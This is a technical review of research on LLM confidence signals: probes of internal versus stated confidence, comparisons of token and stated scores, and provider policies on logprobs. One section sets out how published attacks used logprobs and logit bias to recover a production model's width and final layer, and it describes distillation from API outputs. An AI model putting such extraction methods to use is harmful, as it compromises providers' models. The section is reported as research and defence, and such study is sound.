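Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared where a model represents its chance of being right with where it represents the confidence it will state. They used versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One prompt asked the model to solve a problem, and another asked it only to rate its confidence that it could. They trained one linear probe to predict how often the model would be right in 50 attempts, and another to predict its stated confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variance on new questions, and the second explained up to 85%.

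Each probe identifies a direction in the residual stream. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite. The cosine similarity of the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so the directions were almost perpendicular.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular too. Miao and Ungar therefore removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy and tried to predict stated confidence from what was left. The confidence probe kept 96–99% of its explanatory power. In the reverse test, the accuracy probe kept 72–96%. The model's representations of accuracy and stated confidence seem to have little in common.

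A third prompt asked the model to rate its confidence and then solve the problem in the same reply. For this comparison, Miao and Ungar calculated each direction as the difference between average activations in high and low cases. The similarity between the accuracy and confidence directions was at most 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 with the combined prompt. They call this the reasoning contamination effect. However, they read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the cause may be the combined request rather than the reasoning. The result therefore doesn't conflict with Podolak and Verma's finding that stated confidence improves when a model reasons before rating its answer.

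Miao and Ungar also used the accuracy probe to correct the ratings, steering the model on each question until its average stated confidence matched the probe's estimate. On mathematics problems, this cut the ECE from 14.9% to 3.7% for Llama, from 35.1% to 3.3% for Mistral and from 36.0% to 10.7% for Qwen. A provider could probably get about the same benefit by returning the probe's estimate directly.

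The study collected the ratings before the model had produced any answer, so they measure how hard a question looks rather than how good a particular answer is. The researchers also built the steering direction partly from prompts that told the model how confident to be, for example to stay below 20 on most problems, so part of that direction may represent following an instruction.

### Certainty as the default

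The format of the rating can hide uncertainty that the model would express another way. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave 450 short stories to Qwen3-4B in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. The model can be certain where the pencil is if the story rules out two boxes, but if the story rules out only one, the model can say only that the pencil might be in the blue box.

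The model handled the certain cases well in every format. In the 300 uncertain cases, how often it expressed certainty depended on how it had to answer:

| Format | Reply that counted as certain | Uncertain cases in which the model expressed certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "is" instead of "might" | 14% |
| Option to say "I don't know" | any other answer | 27% |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 5 | 80% |

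The 14% excludes 61 replies that listed the possibilities or repeated the story. The 80% may be too high because the prompt for a score was ambiguous. A score of 5 might reflect certainty that nobody can tell where the pencil is.

The researchers then used transcoders, tools that break a network's computation into simpler features, to find out how the model chose between "is" and "might". A small set of features produced "might". When the researchers switched off the 20 most important ones, the share of uncertain cases the model got right fell from 99% to 0%. Switching off the top 20 features for certainty changed nothing. The model seems to express certainty by default, unless the uncertainty features are active enough to override it.

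Strengthening those 20 features corrected 32 of 34 errors in the word format and 30 of 82 in the "I don't know" format, but only 1 of 241 in the score format. In those 241 cases the model had given the score 5 an average probability of 95%, and the added uncertainty was not enough to change that score. The test used one small model with reasoning turned off.

### Whether the findings conflict

Most of these findings are compatible, because a model can judge its answer and still report the judgement badly. Suppose the retailer's model internally rates its answer about returning a coat at 60% and its answer about a delivery at 90%. If later layers push all ratings towards 100%, the model might state 90% and 95%. Recalibration could correct those figures, but if the model stated 95% for both answers, it could not recover the difference between their ratings.

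The experiments on Gemma mainly concern how the model forms and retrieves its judgement. Zhao and colleagues traced the circuit at the last position before the rating, where it could distort what the model retrieves. The pencil stories show a similar loss late in the process, since the same features changed the model's words but not its scores.

Broader comparisons also suggest that much of a model's internal information about its confidence is lost when it states that confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports only a weak average association between stated confidence and confidence computed from the logits across 30 models, though it was stronger for easier questions and stronger base models. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence had a correlation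 of 0.086 with measures taken from the models' behaviour and activations, although those measures agreed moderately with each other.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, found that probes on models that forecast events were much better calibrated than the probabilities the models stated. But the probes had the advantage of learning from forecasts with known outcomes, 11,835 of them for each probe on two of the models. The stated probabilities were not corrected in this way, and recalibrating them on the same forecasts might have closed part of the gap.

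A model's stated confidence may be unreliable partly because the stored judgement it reports is itself only weakly related to whether the answer is correct. Kumaran found that Gemma 4's activations at the post-answer position predicted whether the model would later keep its answer (AUROC 0.94) far better than whether the answer was right (0.66).

Two studies have conflicting results on whether a model evaluates how well an answer fits the question, and this conflict is harder to explain. If a model does this, then for a question about someone's occupation, substituting "board game" for the answer should lower its confidence much more than substituting "politician". In Zhao and colleagues' test on Qwen2.5-3B, unrelated and plausible substitutes had almost the same effect. But when Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B to check answers it had not written, it separated right answers from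 wrong ones better when the wrong answers were unrelated to the question. Its $d'$, a measure of this separation that is 0 when the verdicts are no better than guessing, was 5.08 with unrelated wrong answers and 2.57 with plausible ones.

The larger model may be better at judging fit. But Zhao and colleagues also tested only selected errors and measured ratings instead of yes-or-no verdicts, and either difference could matter. Running their substitutions on Gemma's ratings would help settle the question.

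### What remains untested in closed models

None of these studies examined the internal workings of a closed commercial model, because all the methods need access to the activations. The interventions used open models with 3 to 31 billion parameters. Kumaran also tested GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 3, but only through their outputs.

It is therefore unknown whether a model such as GPT-6 Astra stores a judgement just after its answer, or whether a similar circuit inflates the number it states. The results for Magistral suggest that long reasoning may change the mechanism, but that model is small and put about 92% of its ratings in the top class. These studies also do not show whether rewarding a model for honest confidence figures changes the stored judgement or only how the model reports it. Providers could run these experiments on their own models.

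The retailer can test the effect of format without access to the model's internals by asking the model to state its confidence both in words and as a number for the same graded answers. It can then use the format that better separates right answers from wrong ones.

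## Which score better predicts whether an answer is right

A company that gets logprobs from its provider can have both scores for the same answer, but researchers disagree about which to trust. *Just Ask for Calibration* favoured stated confidence in models trained with RLHF. A year later, *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) found that token probabilities did better on less common questions. Kim and Kang have since shown that the comparison depends heavily on how researchers measure token confidence.

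The 2023 study had no access to token probabilities, so it compared stated confidence with a sampling method based on the share of matching answers when each question was asked ten times. Even among studies that use token probabilities, the text before the answer can determine which score does better.

### One answer, three prompts

Kim and Kang tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions from four datasets, giving 20 combinations of 734 to 1,155 questions each. The models replied with a short guess and the probability that it was right. Keeping the guess, stated probability and grade fixed, Kim and Kang then measured the guess's token confidence (the geometric mean of its token probabilities) in three contexts. In the first, the prompt was the bare question followed by "Answer:". In the second, "Answer:" opened the model's reply instead. The third used the original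 prompt, which had asked for a guess and a probability.

| Score | Mean AUROC | Mean ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.433 |
| Token confidence, bare question | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token confidence, "Answer:" in the reply | 0.549 | 0.297 |
| Token confidence, original prompt | 0.757 | 0.308 |

Stated confidence was clearly better than token confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones when the prompt was the bare question, but token confidence was better with the original prompt. Token confidence had a higher AUROC with the original prompt than with the bare question in all 20 combinations, so the prompt changed how token confidence ranked the answers and did not just shift its scores up or down. The better measure changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only statistically clear differences.

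The average ECEs are almost the same because large changes in opposite directions nearly cancel out. Token confidence was too low in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question, and too high in all 20 after the original prompt. Which context gave the lower ECE therefore depended on how often the model was right. The original prompt gave the lower ECE in 8 of the 10 combinations with accuracy above 50%, and in none of those with accuracy below 50%. Changing the context changed the difference in ECE between stated and token confidence by 0.287 on average, about as much as the average size of that difference with the bare question (0.304). By ECE too, the better score changed in 8 combinations.

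When Kim and Kang added the parts of the prompt one at a time, telling the model to give only a short guess improved the ranking most, raising the AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722 when the reply opened with "Answer:". The request for a probability changed the AUROC by only −0.002. After a bare question, a chat model is probably more likely to begin a full sentence, so the probability of a two-word answer partly measures whether the model would have been so brief.

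The retailer gets the better token confidence score by default, because the logprobs in an API reply are computed under the prompt that produced the answer. It would lose this advantage if it scored stored answers under a different prompt. Kim and Kang tested this on a second set of answers, which the models wrote when told only to guess briefly. Token confidence for these answers had an AUROC of 0.775 when scored under that prompt, 0.730 under the one that also asked for a probability, and 0.573 under the bare question.

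The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. It was weaker in base models. It also shrank when the models chose from lettered options. In that format, the score with the higher AUROC never changed, although one model's ECE still shifted considerably. Kim and Kang did not test closed models, long answers or models that reason before answering.

### What a comparison should report

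Kim and Kang turned their results into a checklist for anyone who compares the two scores. The right-hand column shows why each item matters.

| What to report | Evidence from the experiments |
|---|---|
| The prompt and settings that produced the answer | Under the original prompt, answers written there scored 0.187 higher than the same model's answers from another prompt |
| Whether the token score uses the model's own answer | Scoring the reference answer instead raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.783 |
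| The full prompt under which the token score was read | It moved the AUROC difference between the two scores by 0.189 |
| How the token probabilities were combined | First token or geometric mean: a change of 0.03 to 0.07 in the AUROC difference |
| The rule for grading answers | Requiring an exact match moved the ECE difference by 0.181 with the bare question, but by 0.005 with the original prompt |
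| AUROC or another ranking measure, as well as ECE | ECE depends on accuracy, and the two measures can favour different scores |
| The method of calculating ECE | A change of at most 0.027 on average |
| Confidence intervals for the difference | Of 13 apparent changes of winner by AUROC, 5 were not statistically clear |
| The source and exact wording of any answer supplied to the model | Two correct names for the same thing differed by 0.114 in stated confidence |

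Earlier comparisons often omit some details of their method. Kim and Kang examined 15 methods from 12 studies and found that 11 specified the prompt used for the probability-based score. The prompt asked for confidence in five of those 11 methods but not in the other six.

The last item in the checklist comes from a test of what affects stated confidence. The researchers inserted an answer they had chosen and let the model write only the probability. The model gave the reference answer just 0.056 more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. It gave both answers the same figure in 46% of pairs and gave the wrong answer a higher figure in 22%.

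Answers taken from a different question averaged 0.183, compared with 0.761 for plausible wrong answers. The two averages come from different sets of questions, but the gap is large. These models could evidently tell absurd answers from plausible ones, but they were much worse at telling plausible wrong answers from right ones. Gemma 3 could also tell absurd answers from plausible ones, though the small Qwen model in the "board game" test apparently could not.

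### Models that answer without reasoning

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording because the answer is a single letter or digit. Kumaran used them to compare the scores in four models that answered without reasoning. One test was a four-option version of SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and the other was MMLU-Pro. After each answer, Kumaran sent the model a separate request containing the question and the model's answer, asking for a confidence rating either as one of ten classes or as a number from 0 to 100. The table gives the AUROCs for predicting correct answers.

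| Model | Test | Token confidence | Stated class | Stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | SimpleQA | 0.623 | 0.560 | 0.555 |
| Gemma 3 27B | MMLU-Pro | 0.671 | 0.597 | 0.507 |
| Gemma 4 31B | SimpleQA | 0.660 | 0.533 | 0.507 |
| Gemma 4 31B | MMLU-Pro | 0.800 | 0.637 | 0.502 |
| GPT-4o | SimpleQA | 0.742 | 0.587 | 0.606 |
| GPT-4o | MMLU-Pro | 0.728 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 3 235B | SimpleQA | 0.734 | 0.557 | 0.629 |
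| Qwen 3 235B | MMLU-Pro | 0.714 | 0.645 | 0.675 |

Token confidence was the best predictor in every row. The lowest figure, 0.502, comes from an extreme case of sparse scores, since Gemma 4's stated confidence was 100 for more than 98% of those answers.

Token confidence also had much lower ECEs, from 0.019 to 0.071, compared with 0.087 to 0.504 for the stated ratings. The comparison favours token confidence, because Kumaran fitted a temperature (between 3.4 and 7.8) to the token probabilities and left the ratings uncorrected.

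A company with logprobs for models like these would gain little by also asking for a rating. When Kumaran used all three scores together to predict correctness, token confidence alone accounted for 42–87% of the variation they explained. The stated ratings typically added about 2% beyond the other scores.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

Kumaran argues that stated confidence is a poor predictor of whether an answer is right because it mainly reflects something other than correctness. A further request showed each model the question and its answer again, and had it choose between giving that answer to a user and replying "I don't know". The earlier requests had not mentioned this choice.

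Stated confidence was a better predictor of whether the model withheld an answer than of whether the answer was correct. The median difference in AUROC was 0.13 when the model stated its confidence as a class and 0.20 when it gave a number, but only 0.02 for token confidence. The pattern held when Kumaran removed a warning to be careful from the prompt, although GPT-4o then withheld 35% of its SimpleQA answers instead of 72%.

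This gap alone does not show that stated confidence measures something other than likely correctness. Suppose a model makes an honest but rough estimate of whether each answer is right, and withholds every answer it rates below 60%. The estimate perfectly predicts which answers the model withholds, because it determines them, but it predicts correctness only roughly, since some answers rated 80% are wrong and some rated 40% are right.

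To rule out this explanation, Kumaran removed from the stated class whatever a straight-line fit could predict from token confidence. Kumaran reasoned that if stated confidence contained only evidence of correctness plus random noise, the remainder should predict neither correctness nor the model's decision. It still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness, at 0.49. When Kumaran instead removed from token confidence everything it shared with the stated class, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

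The analysis rules out noise that affects only the rating, but not a mistaken judgement that affects both the rating and the decision. For example, a model might overrate answers on topics that are common in its training text, which would raise its stated confidence and lead it to keep the answer. The part of stated confidence that token confidence doesn't explain would then predict the decision but not correctness, as Kumaran found. This test therefore can't distinguish a separate readiness to commit from a poor estimate that the model acts on. Either way, the retailer shouldn't treat a model's willingness to stand by an answer as an independent check on it.

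Kumaran's linear probes on Gemma 4 show the same division. They used the model's activations at the post-answer position, before it had seen the choice between answering and withholding. The probe that predicted this later decision had an AUROC about 0.12 higher than the three confidence scores combined, but the probe that predicted whether the answer was correct did only about as well as those scores.

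Most of this information appeared only once the model had an answer. At the end of the question, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness, compared with 0.94 and 0.66 after the answer. By then, the activations formed two clusters along the decision probe's direction. The smaller one contained 15.7% of the answers, almost the same as the 15.3% that Gemma 4 later withheld. Gemma 3 gave similar results, with 0.95 for the decision and 0.64 for correctness.

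Some difference between the probes is expected, because the decision is the model's own output, while correctness also depends on facts the model may not have learned. But a steering experiment suggests that the model uses the confidence information in its activations when deciding whether to answer. Kumaran took the direction associated with stated confidence in Gemma 4 and removed the part it shared with token confidence. Steering the model towards low confidence along the remainder made it withhold more answers. Steering along the part specific to token confidence also changed its decisions, so they seem to depend on both kinds of confidence.

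### Models that reason first

Reasoning narrows or reverses the advantage of token confidence. Kumaran could compare the scores in seven cases, using two reasoning models and four tests. The two new tests were SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level multiple-choice questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard expert questions that the models answered in their own words.

| Model | Test | Token confidence, AUROC | Stated confidence, AUROC |
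|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3 | SimpleQA | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | MMLU-Pro | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | SuperGPQA | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 235B | SimpleQA | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 235B | MMLU-Pro | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 3 235B | SuperGPQA | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Stated confidence did better in four of the seven cases, including all three on the two hardest tests. The change with reasoning is clearest for Qwen on MMLU-Pro. When it answered without reasoning, token confidence had an AUROC of 0.714 and the stated class 0.645. With reasoning, token confidence fell to 0.54 and the stated class rose to 0.70.

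One reason is that after long reasoning, the model assigns a high probability to its answer letter whether the letter is right or wrong. The request for a confidence rating included the whole reasoning trace, so the model could take any doubts and abandoned attempts into account.

Kumaran tried to make the option's probability more informative by cutting the trace off at 95% of its length and asking for the model's current answer. On SuperGPQA, the models had often not settled on an answer by then, and Gemini's token confidence had an AUROC of only about 0.52. The AUROC rose to 0.58 when token confidence was measured at the end of the trace. One cutoff point is therefore hard to choose for every question. Humanity's Last Exam had no answer options, so its token score came from the text of the answer and is not strictly the same measure.

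In 15 of 16 cases across four reasoning models, stated confidence predicted the model's later decision better than it predicted correctness. The median difference was 0.16.

### Eighty models on one benchmark

A larger comparison seems at first to favour stated confidence more generally. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro. Each model wrote a short explanation, an answer and its confidence as a percentage, and hedged its wording if it was unsure. The researchers calculated token confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities across the whole response. They also had another model, Llama 4 Maverick, read the response without the percentage and score how certain it sounded.

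The score based on hedging did best on average, by roughly 10% on both AUROC and ECE. But some of that lead has little to do with expressed uncertainty. Small models often failed to follow the instructions, and Llama 4 tended to give those responses low scores. Many of those responses were also wrong, which made the hedging score look more predictive. Its AUROC was higher for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model (0.763) than for the 32-billion-parameter one (0.705). Llama 4 was also given the question and the explanation, and may sometimes have given an answer a low score because it detected a mistake.

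For stronger models, the lead was small or absent:

| Model | AUROC: token / number / hedging | ECE: token / number / hedging |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.684 / 0.748 / 0.748 | 0.074 / 0.176 / 0.166 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.707 / 0.721 / 0.744 | 0.091 / 0.177 / 0.162 |
| Grok 3 | 0.703 / 0.790 / 0.774 | 0.164 / 0.081 / 0.097 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 0.791 / 0.733 / 0.726 | 0.042 / 0.099 / 0.092 |

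Among the 13 closed commercial models with token probabilities in the full results, the stated number had the higher AUROC in 11, while token confidence had the lower ECE in 10. This seems to conflict with Kumaran's results for GPT-4o, but the two studies measured different things. Kumaran read the probability of one option. Tao and colleagues averaged over a response that was mostly explanation, so their score also depended on how predictable the wording was. The models in Tao's study also worked through the question before stating a number.

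The same difference in method may explain why studies of reasoning models appear to conflict. Tao and colleagues found that token confidence had the higher AUROC in six of the eight Qwen3 reasoning models they tested, but stated confidence usually did better in the Qwen model that Kumaran tested. An average over the response includes the working, and Ma and colleagues got better-calibrated scores by including the working than by using the final answer alone.

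In all six pairs of base and post-trained models in Tao and colleagues' full results, post-training lowered the ECE of the stated number but raised that of token confidence. Token confidence still became better at ranking answers in five of the six pairs. For a company that recalibrates its scores, the better ranking matters more than the higher ECE. The full results are less uniform than Tao and colleagues' statement that post-training improved all three scores in Qwen3, with lower ECEs and higher AUROCs.

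### Rewording the prompt and changing the answer

A useful score should stay the same when someone rewords the prompt without changing its meaning, but it should change when the answer changes. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten scoring methods with 11 models on four sets of factual questions. To measure robustness, they reworded the instruction in ten ways and calculated how much the score varied when the answer's meaning stayed the same. To measure sensitivity, they sampled ten answers to each question and checked whether scores differed more between answers with different meanings than between equivalent ones.

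| Score, on SciQ / PopQA | AUROC | ECE | Robustness (1 is best) | Sensitivity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer's token probabilities | 0.68 / 0.84 | 0.08 / 0.39 | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.17 / 0.20 |
| P(True) | 0.73 / 0.80 | 0.15 / 0.33 | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.18 / 0.25 |
| Stated confidence | 0.64 / 0.66 | 0.15 / 0.61 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.03 / 0.07 |

Both scores based on token probabilities ranked answers better than stated confidence did. Stated confidence was the most robust of the three, but largely because it hardly changed, even when the model gave an answer with a different meaning.

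The token scores were highly robust to rewording in Xia and colleagues' tests, perhaps because every rewording told the model to be concise. None resembled the bare question that weakened the token scores so much in Kim and Kang's results. A retailer can probably rephrase an instruction safely if the required form of the answer stays the same, but a change from one-line answers to full sentences needs a new test.

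The sensitivity results also show a weakness in AUROC, which can be high even for a score that gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same rating. Xia and colleagues simulated such a score, based only on how hard each question was, and it had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. A real method that uses the model's activations at the end of the question, before any answer exists, had AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.82 on the two datasets, almost as good as the answer's token probabilities.

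Training a model to predict its own accuracy doesn't necessarily make its estimates reliable across subjects. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to estimate their chance of answering a factual multiple-choice question correctly. On questions close to the training data, the estimates followed the models' true accuracy. In other subjects, they followed how concentrated each model's answers were on one option. A company could get this information from the option probabilities, and it does not reveal mistakes that a model makes consistently.

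### Easy classification and hard questions

For simple classification, neither score has a clear advantage in calibration. Karmakar and Chatterjee compared the two in five small open models. On easier tests, such as film reviews and news topics, the difference in ECE was usually small and could favour either score. On MMLU-Pro, where the models were right only 16–29% of the time, stated confidence was less well calibrated than token confidence in all five. Its ECE ranged from 0.608 to 0.783, which was 0.29 to 0.58 higher than token confidence in the same model. Gemma-3-4B had the highest ECE. It was right 16% of the time and stated an average confidence of about 94%.

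Stated confidence can also be missing. Under one of the five prompt wordings, Mistral-7B gave a readable number in only 0.2% of its replies about film reviews and 0.6% of those about news topics. An average over all the wordings would have hidden this failure. The retailer should count replies without a readable number separately and send them to a person.

### Frontier models

Results for the newest commercial models mostly concern stated confidence. Scale AI's leaderboard for the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam ranks models by accuracy. Scale AI also stresses calibration, and calculates a root-mean-square calibration error from the confidence each model states.

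Calibration error can fall without the stated confidence becoming more informative. A model that always states 90% has an error of 0.8 if it is right 10% of the time and 0.4 if it is right half the time, but its AUROC is 0.5 in both cases. A company choosing between models would therefore also need the AUROC, preferably measured on its own questions. Dai and Wang's tests of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed how often a recent model can state 100% confidence and be wrong.

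Asking a model about its general ability is no substitute for measuring its confidence in each answer. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) reports quick experiments in which recent frontier models underestimated their own capabilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their scores on an index of overall capability. A model that underestimates its general ability can still be overconfident about individual answers.

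### Results by type of task

The better score depends on the form of the answer and on whether the model reasons first.

| Task | Better predictor of a right answer | Evidence and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Short classification or multiple choice, without reasoning | Token confidence | AUROC 0.62–0.80, compared with 0.50–0.68 for stated confidence (Kumaran); on easy classification, either score can be better calibrated (Karmakar and Chatterjee) |
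| Factual question with a short answer | Token confidence, read under the prompt that produced the answer | AUROC 0.757, compared with 0.702 (Kim and Kang); also ahead in tests by Xia and colleagues |
| Long text | Not established | These comparisons used short answers or options; one score for a whole text can hide a single wrong fact |
| Reasoning model | Often stated confidence, if the alternative is the final answer's probability | Ahead in 4 of 7 cases (Kumaran); an average over the whole response did better in 6 of 8 Qwen3 models (Tao and colleagues) |

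## Why commercial providers withhold token probabilities

A company can use token probabilities to measure confidence only if its provider returns them as log probabilities (logprobs), and many commercial models no longer return these. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google restrict them in different ways, and the guides and forum replies describing these limits don't explain the reasons for them. Outsiders have suggested several reasons. The best-documented one is that logprobs reveal details of the model, but providers can prevent much of that without withholding logprobs altogether.

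### What each provider returns

| Models | Logprobs | Date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning turned off | November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | November 2026 |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | Yes, with some errors | March 2026 |
| Claude models | No | 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, with interruptions | August 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | August 2026 |
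| Models offered through OpenRouter | 23% of working endpoints | 2025 |

Under OpenAI's rule for GPT-6, the retailer could get logprobs from GPT-6 Luna when using it to sort messages into categories, but not when letting it reason about a complicated refund. OpenAI's guide does not cover GPT-6.2, so a company has to send a test request to find out whether that model returns logprobs.

OpenAI provides logprobs for some GPT-5 models but not all. The first GPT-5 models reject requests for them with the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers got logprobs from four later models, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. On three of the four, asking for two or more alternatives per token caused a server error, although one developer later got 20 from GPT-5.4. A 2026 article from the publisher O'Reilly is therefore too broad in stating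 that OpenAI no longer provides logprobs for GPT-5 models.

Anthropic offers a compatibility layer that lets developers run code written for OpenAI's API on Claude models. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this layer ignores the logprob settings, and it ignores most unsupported settings without an error message. A company that moved its code to Claude could therefore lose its logprobs without warning. According to O'Reilly's article, Anthropic has never returned logprobs.

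Google introduced logprobs and then withdrew them from newer models. Dong announced the feature on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for developers, in July 2025. Customers could see up to 20 alternatives for each token, and Dong suggested using the average logprob to check how well retrieved documents supported an answer. Later, in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that logprobs requests to two preview models had stopped working that day. Another reply reported the same problem with Gemini 2.5.

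In another thread, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the developer J_Kvt could get logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from the newer models, and asked whether that was a bug or a decision. An August 2026 reply called it "WAI" ("working as intended") and said that 3.X models no longer return logprobs. A forum reply is weaker evidence of company policy than official documentation, and this one does not mention Gemini 4.

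Some companies host open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tested the models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 60 providers. Of 710 working endpoints, each a model at a particular provider, 164 returned logprobs. These included Qwen, Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral models. Fireworks AI and Azure returned logprobs for the five most likely tokens, xAI for eight and the others for 20. Choosing an open-weight model does not guarantee logprobs, because the host decides what to return. A company can get them by running the model itself.

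### Distillation

The reason outsiders mention most often is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A competitor could use it to copy some of an expensive model's abilities much more cheaply. O'Reilly's article argues that the risk grows with the amount of information an API returns, and that withholding logprobs slows distillation because each example contains less information.

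Suppose a provider's model gives "30" a probability of 0.7 as the next token, "14" a probability of 0.2 and "28" a probability of 0.1. A reply without logprobs shows only the sampled token. A competitor would need about 400 such replies to estimate the 0.2 with a standard error of 0.02, whereas one reply with logprobs contains all three probabilities.

The same difference appears in the training signal. The competitor's model has a logit $z_k$ and a probability $p_k$ for each token $k$, and training changes the logits to reduce a loss $\mathcal{L}$. If $q_k$ is the original model's probability and $y$ is the token that the software drew, the gradients are

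$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - q_k \;\;\text{(all probabilities)} \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y] \;\;\text{(one token)}$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[k = y]$ is 1 for the drawn token and 0 for every other. Over many draws it averages $q_k$, so both kinds of training push the model in the same direction on average. Training on the probabilities removes the randomness of the draw, so the model can learn from fewer examples.

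It is unclear how many fewer, and O'Reilly's article gives no measurements. According to the article, distillation is possible but suboptimal when an API returns only the top 20 tokens, because the rest of the distribution is missing.

Competitors can also distil a model from its text alone. Anthropic has counted more than 16 million illicit exchanges with its models, although its API returns no logprobs. Withholding logprobs may slow distillation but doesn't prevent it. Another model can learn a great deal from a long worked solution without the probabilities, and a provider can't withhold its answers from paying customers.

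### The width and last layer of a model

Outsiders can also use logprobs to learn how a provider built its model. There is evidence that providers acted on this reason, but none that they acted on the others. In 2024, two groups independently found that ordinary API access exposed part of a commercial model's design.

The leak comes from the unembedding $W_U$, which turns the model's final vector $x$ into logits:

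$$z = W_U\,x$$

A model's vocabulary is much larger than its width, which is the number of entries in $x$. A model might have 100,000 tokens but a width of only 4,096, so it can't produce every possible combination of 100,000 logits.

For example, suppose a model's vocabulary has three tokens, $x$ is a single number and $W_U$ is (2, 1, −1). When $x$ is 2, the logits are (4, 2, −2), and when $x$ is 3, they are (6, 3, −3). For any value of $x$, the logits lie on the same line in three-dimensional space. If $x$ had two entries, the logits would fill a plane.

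In a real model, the sets of logits fill a space with as many dimensions as the model's width. Someone who collects enough complete sets will find that new ones are linear combinations of earlier ones, and that the number of independent sets equals the width. The position of this space depends on the last layer's matrix, $W_U$, so it also reveals that layer up to an unknown change of coordinates. Logprobs can be used in the same way, because they differ from the logits only by a constant that is the same for every token.

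In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) first tested this on open models and recovered the width almost exactly in five of six cases. The exception was GPT-2 Small, where they counted 757 dimensions instead of 768. The 11 missing dimensions are probably the ones Stolfo and colleagues found to have almost no effect on the logits.

Carlini and colleagues then tested five of OpenAI's models with the company's permission. They extracted the last layers of two old models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12, and found that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed all the widths but asked the researchers not to publish those for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

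In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) published their own estimate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's width. Their measurements suggested that it was at most about 4,600 to 4,650. They guessed 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs would raise the measured figure. Models of that width typically have about 7 billion parameters, but GPT-3.5 Turbo could have many more if it used only some of them for each token.

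Carlini and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google, the two companies whose models were vulnerable, changed their APIs to make the attack harder. Several of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, so their account is close to a statement from the providers. However, it explains only the 2024 changes, not the later decisions to withhold logprobs from reasoning models or from Gemini 3.

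The attack also depended on logit bias, a setting that let customers raise or lower the logits of tokens they chose. APIs returned only a few logprobs per token, far fewer than the attack needed, but changing the logits made them return logprobs for other tokens. Customers ordinarily use logit bias to block unwanted words or steer the model towards permitted ones.

An outsider who can set logit bias can recover the logits even without logprobs, by raising a token's bias until the model picks it. The bias required shows how far the token's logit was below the top one. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, the most precise method of this kind needed 3.7 requests per logit, compared with 0.25 for a method that also used logprobs. Withholding logprobs made the attack take about 15 times as many requests but did not prevent it. Removing logit bias would have been more effective, since Finlayson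 and colleagues knew of no way to recover the full set of logits without it.

The damage from such a leak also seems limited. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning a model's last layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer. They were more concerned about what later attacks might reveal.

### Numerical precision

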